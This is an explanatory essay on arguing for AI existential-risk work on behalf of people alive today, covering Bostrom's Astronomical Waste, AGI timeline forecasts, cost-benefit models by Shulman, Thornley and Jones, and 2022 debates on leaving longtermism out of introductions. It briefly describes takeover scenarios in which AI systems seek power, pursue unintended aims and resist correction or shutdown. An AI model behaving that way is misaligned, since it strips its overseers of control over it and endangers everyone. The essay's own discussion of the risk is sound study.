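# AI existential risk as a threat to people alive today: how safety researchers made the argument and what it changes

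## Two ways of counting what an AI catastrophe would cost

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to build a good future. In the scenario that most worries AI safety researchers, a company builds systems that outperform people at nearly all work, the systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and humans lose the power to correct them or switch them off. Many of these researchers began working to reduce the risk because of an argument about the enormous number of people who might live in future centuries. Since about 2021, many have argued that the case for their work does not depend on those future people, because the catastrophe could come soon enough to kill people alive today.

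In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the clearest case. Survival under rulers whom nobody could ever remove might also count. A global catastrophe, by contrast, kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who may recover.

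How bad extinction would be depends on whether the non-existence of good future lives is itself a loss. On an impersonal view it is, whereas on a person-affecting view an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. If everyone on Earth freely decided to have no children, lived a long and contented life, and died of old age, it would be hard to find anyone who had lost out, but on the impersonal view the loss would still be very large. The usual case for longtermism, the view that safeguarding future generations is among the most important moral tasks we face today, relies on the impersonal view. Strong longtermism makes it the most important one. In *Why I am not a longtermist*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes longtermism's core belief as the idea that each of a potential quadrillion or more future people matters as much as any single person today.

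### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

Bostrom's paper begins by estimating how many lives are forgone when space settlement is delayed. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If a future civilisation could sustain ten billion people around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every second of delay forgoes more than 10¹³ lives, or ten trillion. The figure is far higher if simulated people count. Bostrom assumed 10⁴² computer operations per second for each star and 10¹⁷ for a human brain, which gave him roughly 10²⁹ lives lost per second. He did not care much about the exact numbers, only that they were huge.

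Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, though the losses from delay alone would favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Such a delay would forfeit only a tiny part of the future that extinction would forfeit entirely. He reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If the usable future lasts a billion years, one per cent of it is ten million.

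Bostrom then asked what changes for a utilitarian who takes the person-affecting view. About six billion people were alive in 2003, and sudden extinction would have taken perhaps 40 years of life from each of them on average. He called this a large disaster, but one in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Future people hardly count in this total, even though many will certainly exist, because almost anything we do that has a large effect on the future also changes who gets born. A different policy leads to different couples and conceptions, so it usually makes no particular future person worse off.

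Bostrom also noted in the paper that some people now living might survive long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, including a cure for ageing. He thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. Later writers mostly passed over this complication. A person-affecting utilitarian who accepts it has a reason to want the technology sooner, since people who die of old age before it arrives miss these benefits. In 2026 Bostrom based a whole paper on this idea, arguing for developing superintelligence fairly soon.

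Readers of the 2003 paper mainly took up its point about safety. An investor who blogs as Peter (2007), in a post also called *Astronomical Waste*, summarised the paper as showing that philanthropy should go primarily toward preventing the extinction of intelligent life, and filed the post under artificial intelligence. The meaning of the phrase also shifted. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, people who cite it in support of longtermism typically mean the loss from never expanding into space, or from doing so badly, rather than the loss from doing so late.

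Getting from there to AI takes one more, empirical step. If even a slight cut in extinction risk outweighs almost everything else, a donor needs to know which extinction risk is largest and which she can reduce. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, supplied people willing to pursue that question. *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, by the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2022), outlines how the work came to be funded. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set out to identify cost-effective charities. Dustin Moskovitz, who had made a fortune at Facebook, funded them and then widened his giving to larger causes, including existential risk as a subject of its own. This is how the researcher Ajeya Cotra came to be paid to forecast when powerful AI would arrive.

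### The argument from people now living

Yglesias found it odd that people working on AI risk called themselves longtermists, since their central claim was that current AI research had a significant chance of causing human extinction within 20 to 40 years. People don't need a special theory of the future to object to that. He compared them to an aid worker who, while studying a bed-net programme, discovers a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifespan of people alive today. She would need to convince others that the parasite was real, and the outlook that led her to study bed nets would hardly matter.

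Set out in steps, the present-people argument runs:

1. AI could kill everyone.
2. The chance of this is not tiny.
3. It could happen within the lifetimes of people now living.
4. Work done now can lower the chance.
5. So the work is worth doing, even if future generations count for nothing.

Short timelines, meaning forecasts that AI will soon match or exceed people across most work, supply the third premise but not the second, because powerful AI could arrive next year and turn out to be safe. They may even weaken the fourth premise, since a danger that arrives in two years leaves little time for research to produce results, though they may strengthen the case for slowing development.

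Evidence for the second premise is largely expert judgement, and the experts are not a neutral sample. The February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* found a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The published data include answers from only 59 people, all of whom attended a summit on existential security. A commenter pointed out that people who think such AI is very far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. The question also combines two outcomes that the present-people argument has to keep separate, because a disempowered population might still be alive.

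Barak accepts part of the argument even though he rejects longtermism outright. He thinks nobody can estimate the probability of events decades away to better than an order of magnitude, so he considers calculations involving tiny probabilities and vast populations meaningless. If a thousand experts estimated existential risk, he suggests, what one of them had eaten for breakfast could shift the average by more than 0.001 per cent. Yet he fully agrees on the need to act on near-term risks, and writes that most people would want to prevent near-term total destruction if someone made a convincing case that it was a real possibility. He is less comfortable with the fourth premise, because safety researchers cannot directly see whether they have made a catastrophe less likely. He would have them work on measurable, shorter-range problems.

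The argument also supports reducing AI risk without showing that it should come before everything else. A donor could accept every step and still believe that malaria nets save more people alive today per dollar.

### Eighty million people in expectation

About eight billion people are alive today. Suppose a programme of safety research lowers the chance that AI kills all of them from 10% to 9%. One per cent of eight billion is 80 million, so the programme saves 80 million living people in expectation. This figure is an average over two outcomes, a 99% chance that the programme makes no difference to who lives and a 1% chance that it saves everyone.

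If future people are counted, the same percentage point is worth ten trillion lives on Barak's figure of a quadrillion potential lives, or 125,000 times the original 80 million. Bostrom's more cautious figure is 10²³ lives for a single century of a settled supercluster, and one per cent of that is more than ten trillion times the 80 million. Numbers this large explain a claim by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quoted with dismay by Barak, that $100 spent on AI safety would in expectation save the equivalent of a trillion lives. They also explain why a longtermist can tolerate a very small second premise. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a quadrillion people is still worth a million lives in expectation, compared with eight lives for the same chance of saving eight billion people.

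The 80 million assumes that the catastrophe would happen at once. If it came later, some of the people it would have killed would already have died of other causes. Roughly 60 million people die each year. At that rate, about 7.4 billion of today's eight billion will be alive in ten years, and the percentage point will then represent 74 million people. In 25 years it will represent about 65 million at the same rate, but the actual figure will be lower because the group's death rate climbs as it ages. If people today have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumed in 2003, about half of them will have died by the late 2060s. Almost none will be alive by the middle of the next century.

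The later a catastrophe happens, the less people alive today lose, and the loss shrinks faster when counted in years of life than in deaths. Eight billion people with 40 years each have 320 billion years ahead of them, and one per cent of that is 3.2 billion. After 25 years, they would together have lived more than half of those years. A catastrophe at that point would still kill four-fifths of the people now living, but it would take less than half as many years of life from them as a catastrophe today.

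If we count future people and assume humanity could otherwise last a billion years, the loss from extinction is almost the same whether it happens in 2030 or 2130.

### A near danger and a long loss

How soon a danger arrives is a separate question from how far into the future its losses extend, though people often confuse the two. An AI system that killed everyone in 2030 would be a near danger, and its losses would extend very far into the future if lives that never happen count as losses. An asteroid due in 2500 would be a distant danger with equally long-lasting losses, but the present-people argument gives no reason to prepare for it. A severe earthquake next year would be a near danger, with most of its losses ending within a generation or two.

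The word "longtermism" describes a view about how far into the future losses count, not about when the danger will arrive, so a longtermist can be as alarmed as anyone about next year. A newcomer who hears AI risk called a longtermist cause may still conclude that the danger is a century away. Replacing "longtermism" with "existential risk" doesn't remove the far future from the discussion, because existential risk is defined in terms of humanity's long-term potential. "Extinction" has a narrower meaning, which suits an argument about people alive today.

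### When the danger might fall

In 2020 Cotra published a report on when "transformative AI", meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the industrial revolution, might become affordable to build. She used the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would need. She forecast about a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052, which gave a person of 30 a fair chance of living to see it. In August 2022, in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved her median from 2052 to about 2040 and put the chance by 2030 at roughly 15%.

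Scott Alexander, a blogger who proposed in 2022 that introductions to AI risk leave out longtermism, later examined where Cotra's original forecast had gone wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces much of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods get more out of the same computing power. Cotra had assumed about 30% a year, but the actual rate was around 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of a little under four at the assumed rate and 243 at the actual rate. She had written at the time that she had spent less effort on this component than on any other.

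Other forecasts shortened too. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was still 50 years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most tasks. By February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median date was 2033, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, although both dates had moved two years later over the previous twelve months.

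The most conservative current forecast comes from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, based on answers from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The strict test required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

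There is reason to think those dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters were among those who underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

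The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is at the other end. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace a leading company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. It put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Three months earlier, the most bullish of the forecasters had given even odds of reaching the research milestone before 2029. The biggest influence on the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so it describes what happens if one important kind of safety work, slowing AI development, fails.

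Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of the METR report but argues that faster automation of AI research does not show that the resulting systems will soon master fields where useful data is slow to collect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives the research milestone a somewhat under 50% chance of arriving in 2027. He also distinguishes several dates that "timelines" can refer to, including when a capability arrives, when human decisions stop mattering, and when everyone is physically dead. Only the last date determines how many people alive today the catastrophe would kill, and it could come well after the first. Mowshowitz also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, sees a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months.

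This disagreement affects the count of living people less than the intensity of the debate suggests. Each percentage point of risk would mean close to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive if the catastrophe came in 2027, and still more than 60 million if it came in 2050. A sceptic of the present-people argument would do better to dispute the size of the risk, or the claim that anyone knows how to reduce it.

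## The government cost-benefit argument: Shulman, Thornley and Jones

Governments put a price on preventing deaths when they decide whether a safer road or a cleaner power station is worth the money. In October 2021 Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, applied this practice to existential risk in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. According to the notes to *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021), US agencies would spend up to $4 million to save one citizen's life, so the death of every American would be a loss of $1,300 trillion. The philosopher Toby Ord had estimated the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Cutting that risk by 1%, or 0.17 percentage points, would be worth about $2.2 trillion to the US government,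 even if it ignored foreigners and future generations. Shulman thought a sensible programme could do this for far less.

The same reasoning had helped NASA get money to scan the sky for asteroids, although Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs should be expected in only about one century in a million. Ord's estimate for AI, 10% over the next century, is 100,000 times higher. Shulman attributed the lack of spending to politics. He said governments pay for flood defences in the years after a flood but lose interest as memories fade, and there has been no AI catastrophe to prompt similar spending.

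Economists call the price of a prevented death the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people will pay for a small cut in their own risk of dying. They can ask people directly, or look at what people spend on bike helmets and airbags and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

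### The $400 billion package

Shulman worked the idea out in full with the philosopher Elliott Thornley in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They ask whether the US government should fund a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They count only global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people.

Their estimate of the danger comes mostly from Ord, who puts the risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. The world will have fewer than nine billion people until 2035, so a catastrophe that killed at least five billion would kill at least five in nine. The average American therefore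 has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The measures add up to $319.6 billion, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in five steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
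2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the transportation department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. Discounting by 7% a year, the highest rate in federal guidance, leaves $646 billion.
5. About 80% of the American life-years at stake in a 2035 catastrophe belong to people who were already alive in 2025. Their share is about $517 billion.

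The package passes the cost-benefit test even if the government counts only benefits to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley also chose these inputs to make the test hard to pass. They think a risk cut of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which raises the ratio of benefits to costs above 5. Using the department's main value for a life and a discount rate of 3% raises it above 20.

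| Inputs | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit ÷ $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Americans alive today only | 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Cautious, all Americans | 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Larger cut in risk | 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8.1 |
| Shulman and Thornley's preferred inputs | 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20.1 |

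If the 80% share also holds for the preferred inputs, Americans alive today still get back about 16 times the cost.

### How much the inputs can bear

The weakest input is the cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that differ in all the ways we are uncertain about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand. This makes the number easier to picture but gives little evidence for it. By their own estimate of the danger, a cut of 0.1 points would remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk, which seems modest, but a cut of 0.5 points would remove more than a quarter, which is a lot to expect from research grants, treaties and better laboratories. Still, with their preferred values for lives and discounting, the package would break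 even at about 0.025 points.

A forum post, *the value of a statistical life is not a good metric*, also questions the official value of a life. It contrasts the transportation department's newer figure of $13.2 million with an average fine of $12,000 for a workplace death, and concludes that the metric doesn't reflect what governments spend or how citizens feel. A fine is a poor measure of what a government would pay to prevent a death, but the post is right that official values don't reliably predict budgets. Shulman and Thornley need only the weaker claim that the government's own rules would justify the spending.

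They also apply a threshold used in medicine, $100,000 for each year of life in good health. With the cautious estimate of risk reduction, the package is then worth about $412 billion, barely more than its rounded cost of $400 billion. If 80% of that value goes to Americans alive today, their share is $330 billion, which covers the original cost estimate of $319.6 billion but not the rounded one. The package as a whole fails the older, stricter threshold of $50,000, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would pass.

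At most $10 billion of the package is for AI safety and governance. Nearly all the rest is for pandemic measures, including an estimated $122 billion for a network that would monitor waterways and wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. These measures also have a separate justification. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. This justification doesn't apply to the AI spending, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the 0.1 points comes from the AI money.

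On the cautious inputs, and counting only Americans alive today, spending $10 billion on AI safety pays for itself if it lowers the ten-year risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. Ord's 10% for the century is about 1% per decade, so the money would need to remove around one five-hundredth of the AI risk. His estimate covers all existential catastrophes from AI, including any that leave people alive under AI rule, but the calculation assumes that every one kills at least five billion people. If only half did, the required share would double and still be small. To reject the spending on these numbers, a sceptic would have to think it almost useless or think the danger far smaller than Ord does. She could still object that nobody has shown that another $10 billion of safety research would reduce the risk by even the required amount.

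### Why longtermists would want a limit

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, and their chapter appears in a collection called *Essays on Longtermism*. But they think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for governments. If the non-existence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, then a tiny cut in existential risk justifies almost any sacrifice by people today. A government that took this seriously might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and might keep isolated colonies of people underground, trained to rebuild civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to fund these measures, and voters would remove it from office.

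Cost-benefit analysis has a built-in limit because it starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety. US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration, so advocates would be asking officials to apply a familiar procedure to a neglected subject. The remaining obstacle is that a safer world benefits everyone a little, while the person who campaigns for it bears much of the burden. Longtermists are willing to campaign for the sake of future people, and their work also benefits the present generation.

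According to Shulman and Thornley, a government that followed this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one with a strong longtermist policy. At current levels of spending, both would start with many of the same projects, including AI safety research. When the chapter was written, the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. Each further project would reduce risk by less, partly because the projects overlap. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. Halving the other chance as well lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

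The policies differ in places. A strong longtermist government would spend more and would build refuges for survivors, which do little for most people now alive. It would also move money from preventing nuclear war to AI and pandemics, because Ord puts the century's risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5% but the risk of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists persuade citizens to pay extra for future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year. But Shulman and Thornley don't want longtermists to push governments, even in private, to go beyond what citizens will pay for, since people who fear being sacrificed for the future have good reason to keep longtermists away from power.

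"Almost as much" is the least secure part of the argument. The pathogen example shows how returns can diminish, but its numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly returns to AI safety spending diminish. If a safe outcome required a long and expensive slowdown in AI development, the two policies could differ greatly.

### Ord's objections and Thornley's replies

Ord commented at length when Shulman and Thornley posted a draft online. He liked the project and agreed that concern for people now alive could justify substantial government spending, but he didn't think the draft's numbers supported its conclusion. The United Kingdom has about a fifth as many people as the United States and, on his figures, values a life at about a fifth as much. If it bought the same package alone, its benefit-cost ratio would be about 25 times lower, so even the favourable American ratio of 20 would fall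 to 0.8.

Ord also pointed out that officials should judge each part of a package separately. If the package as a whole only just pays for itself, some parts probably don't, and a government should leave those out. Officials are also usually wary of large programmes whose value depends on educated guesswork. Ord expected the US government to end up with a notably smaller package than the one proposed, which would leave more for longtermist arguments to add.

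Thornley accepted the point about separate parts and said that a fuller analysis would have to deal with it. He thought each measure would plausibly pass with reasonable inputs in place of the deliberately harsh ones, and he wrote a new paragraph with less conservative ratios. He also suggested that smaller countries could share the cost. Ord answered that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, and that a case which relies on them gives less support to the claim that governments need nothing beyond cost-benefit analysis. Thornley agreed but took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which was worthwhile for America even if it acted alone and became a better deal if other countries joined. On the guesswork, he said that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high. That is fair, but an official may reasonably wonder whether guesses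 from people who work on the danger are unbiased.

The two men also disagreed about what the test is for. Ord thought cost-benefit analysis a weak way to persuade politicians and voters, many of whom find it boring or repellent. He saw nothing undemocratic in appealing to future generations, since we often admire leaders who act on a moral view before the public shares it, and he cited the end of slavery. He also rejected the charge that longtermism demands too much sacrifice, arguing that a longtermist can hold that everyone counts equally whenever they live and still limit the sacrifices a government may impose. He suggested that in the long run the world might spend 1% of its output on protecting its future.

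Thornley's reply narrowed the disagreement considerably. He said that he and Shulman were proposing a rule for what governments should fund, and that advocates could use longtermist arguments to help get those things funded. He granted that some longtermist arguments don't overshoot, but complained that officials can't use them to work out how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. That seems to me the better defence of the chapter, because officials can work this out from the price of a statistical life, whatever its weaknesses, but not from the claim that the future matters a great deal.

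### Jones's model of spending on AI alone

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone, without pandemics or nuclear war. He begins by comparing it with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade or two. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of US output per person, or over 5% of it each year for twenty years. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole 1% risk, so the right amount to spend depends on how much of that risk spending can remove.

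In Jones's model, a person divides her income between consumption and reducing the risk, and at the end of the period, about ten years, the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. She should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do her as much good as consumption. This gives a simple rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness of the risk to spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

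The last term is measured in years of consumption. Americans each consume about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption. Jones assumes a 1% risk, and that spending 1% more lowers that risk by 0.01% of its value. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

The baseline of his full model assumes that half of the 1% risk cannot be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. The best level of spending falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove at most a fifth of the risk. These figures give no weight to future generations. Adding one future generation the size of today's population raises the best level of spending in the baseline to 29.5% of GDP.

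Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs, again with no weight on future generations. In 33.1% of runs it was zero, generally because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, such as an initial risk between zero and 2%, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that spending at least 1% of GDP is right. For the United States, 1% would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones told him that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

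The large shares are hard to reconcile with the paper's valuations. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income. Jones values removing half a percentage point of risk at 0.6 of a year's income, so the third of a point that this spending removes is worth about 0.4. The model seems to weigh the benefit against one year of reduced consumption, although the spending lasts ten. If all ten years count, the first dollar in the baseline returns only about 40 cents, and the best amount to spend is nothing. The simple rule holds up better because it assumes the earliest spending does the most good. Its 1.8% of a year's GDP, spread over ten years, comes to 0.18%, or about $56 billion, a year.

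How much the spending reduces risk matters more here than any weight on future people. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower it by at least 0.1 points, over twenty times as much, though their figure covers three dangers. Neither figure comes from data. Shulman and Thornley priced a list of specific projects, with about $1 billion a year for AI, while Jones considered spending shares of the whole economy. The argument based on people alive today is much more convincing for the first few billion dollars than for the next few hundred billion, unless someone can say what the larger sum would buy.

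In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, noted one difficulty with the comparison to Covid-19. The costs of fighting the pandemic were well defined, but it is less clear what an investment in AI safety consists of. Most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, so it may not be possible to make AI safer without changing the pace of progress. Jones takes the development of AI as given. If the most effective measure were to slow it down, that would harm people who might have lived longer with AI's help, and his model leaves out this harm.

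## The 2022 proposal to leave longtermism out of introductions to AI risk

Shulman and Thornley wanted to give officials a case for safety spending that did not require them to accept longtermism. During 2022, people in effective altruism debated whether they should also leave longtermism out when introducing newcomers to AI risk. Many newcomers joined the movement through introductory fellowships, discussion courses lasting several weeks, which often taught longtermism before AI risk. A student might have to decide whether people living tens of thousands of years from now matter as much as she does before she heard why anyone thought AI was dangerous.

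### Nanda's two claims

Neel Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, proposed leaving longtermism out of introductions to AI risk ("EA" is effective altruism and "x-risk" is existential risk). He published the post in February, soon after joining Anthropic, where he researched how AI models work internally. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. He gave people alive today somewhat more weight than people in the near future and much more than people in the distant future, and he did not really identify as a longtermist. He thought none of this had important implications for what he should do.

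He thought two claims were enough to justify most of what the movement asked of people: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that pandemics, including engineered ones, have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%, but he asked newcomers to accept only the 1% figure. Each further claim in an argument is another one that a listener may reject, and these two were already strange enough. He thought newcomers were right to be sceptical of them, and wanted introductory courses to address that scepticism instead of teaching moral philosophy.

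Nanda's short case for the AI claim starts from the human brain. Evolution produced it under tight constraints, since brains use a lot of energy and must fit through the birth canal, so engineers can plausibly do better. A less intelligent species may then end up like gorillas, which survive mainly because humans want them to. Developers also find it hard to specify the right objective, and a highly capable system that makes plans and understands power may have reason to seek it in pursuit of the wrong objective. The field of AI was less than 70 years old, and Nanda reckoned that a research paradigm lasts 10 to 30 years, so even if current methods failed, their successors could reach human level while he was still alive.

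Nanda argued that even a small chance of disaster deserves a serious effort, comparing the risk to that of bridges and planes, which people expect to have far less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But engineers know much more about making bridges safer than researchers know about making AI safer. Nanda accepted that someone could reasonably agree with both claims and still consider climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem, though he disagreed. He added that longtermism might matter a great deal to the case for anyone who rejected both claims, but that such a person should then object to most of the movement's spending.

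### "You and everyone you know"

In April, Scott Alexander made nearly the same proposal in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He had read Nanda's post without noticing the similarity, and he apologised in the comments for "accidentally plagiarizing him". Using Cotra's forecast, he told readers under about 50 that unaligned AI might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought this was a more efficient way to make people care than an argument about their distant descendants.

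Alexander gave three reasons for talking to non-philosophers about existential risk instead of longtermism. This approach presents an urgent problem without first asking people to accept a disputed moral theory. It avoids the complaint that longtermists neglect people who are suffering now. It also focuses debate on whether we are likely to die soon, which matters more to the case than whether anyone can predict how their actions will affect the year 30,000. He made an exception for philosophers who are motivated by longtermism, who he thought should say so.

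He then asked whether longtermists ever reach different conclusions from "thoughtful short-termists", people who plan carefully for the next hundred years or so. He thought they did, but rarely in ways that affect practice. For instance, a longtermist might fund research that raises economic growth by 0.01% a year, which would make the world only 1% richer after a century but about 2.7 times as rich after 10,000 years. However, he rarely saw longtermists fund such work unless it also had nearer benefits, because most of them expected AI to end or transform civilisation within the century.

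His main example is a donor who can either save one billion people from poverty with certainty or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, ending it for a billion people is worth as much as preventing 100 million deaths. A 1% chance of saving ten billion people also prevents 100 million deaths in expectation, so a donor who counts only living people has no reason to prefer either option.

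A longtermist also counts the people who would never be born if the war happened. Adding one future generation of ten billion doubles the value of trying to prevent the war, to 200 million lives, and a longtermist counts many more generations. If the chance of preventing the war were only 0.5%, the short-termist would choose the poverty programme, but the longtermist would still try to prevent the war.

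Alexander admitted that he had rigged the example, since almost nobody gets to save a billion people from poverty with certainty. In his more realistic comparison, a one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse is worth the lives of about 7,000 people alive today. Charities of the kind GiveWell recommends for their cost-effectiveness could save that many for about $30 million, so a short-termist should prefer them only if safety work costs more than $30 million for each one-in-a-million cut in risk. Alexander doubted that longtermists were asking for that much money for so small a cut. He thought nobody could reliably calculate odds that small, and that $30 million would probably buy a much larger reduction.

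One commenter found the price quite believable because the world is big and hard to change. In August 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated that work on existential risk and work on global health were roughly equally cost-effective if future people weren't counted. The agreement Alexander described holds only if safety work is cheap enough.

Other commenters questioned whether his pitch was easier to accept. One who often talked with newcomers had found that they more readily believed that future people matter than that AI might kill them personally. Another, who taught the introductory course, asked students how many people a danger would kill in an average year. A 10% chance of extinction over a century comes to an average of about seven million deaths a year, 17 times as many as malaria causes. A 1% chance comes to 700,000, which is still more than malaria, and a 0.1% chance comes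 to 70,000.

These averages fall in proportion to the probability, which matters if the probability is in doubt. A third commenter called the published arguments for a high risk brittle and said his own estimate came largely from years of working on the subject, which he couldn't pass on in a few paragraphs. He pointed out that a longtermist can accept that doubt, because even a one-in-a-thousand chance over 30 years would leave AI among the most important problems. Alexander's listener needs a better estimate, because leaving out longtermism's disputed moral premise makes the case depend more heavily on the probability, which is also disputed.

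### One person's chance of dying

In July, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022) made the case still more personal. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* compared AI with everything else that might kill its author, a 23-year-old man in the United Kingdom, within 30 years. He took the yearly chance of AGI from Cotra's forecast and the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, 7.9%, from a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He used British actuarial tables for the chance of dying from other causes.

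This gave him a 3.7% chance of dying because of AI by 2052 and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. If he did die by then, the chance that AI would be the cause was 3.7 divided by 9, or 41%. No single ordinary cause accounts for more than about a quarter of deaths in the tables, so his risk from the largest of them would be roughly 1.3%. The author thought the figures he had borrowed were too low. His own rough guess was a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does, which would put the risk from AI at about 12.5% by that year.

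The calculation uses Carlsmith's figure as a chance of death, though the figure covers any permanent loss of human power to AI. The author also warned that his sources might be biased upward, since hardly anyone outside effective altruism had studied these questions seriously. A commenter on the post, nostalgebraist, found a small error in the spreadsheet, which counted some AI deaths in years when the author would already have died of something else.

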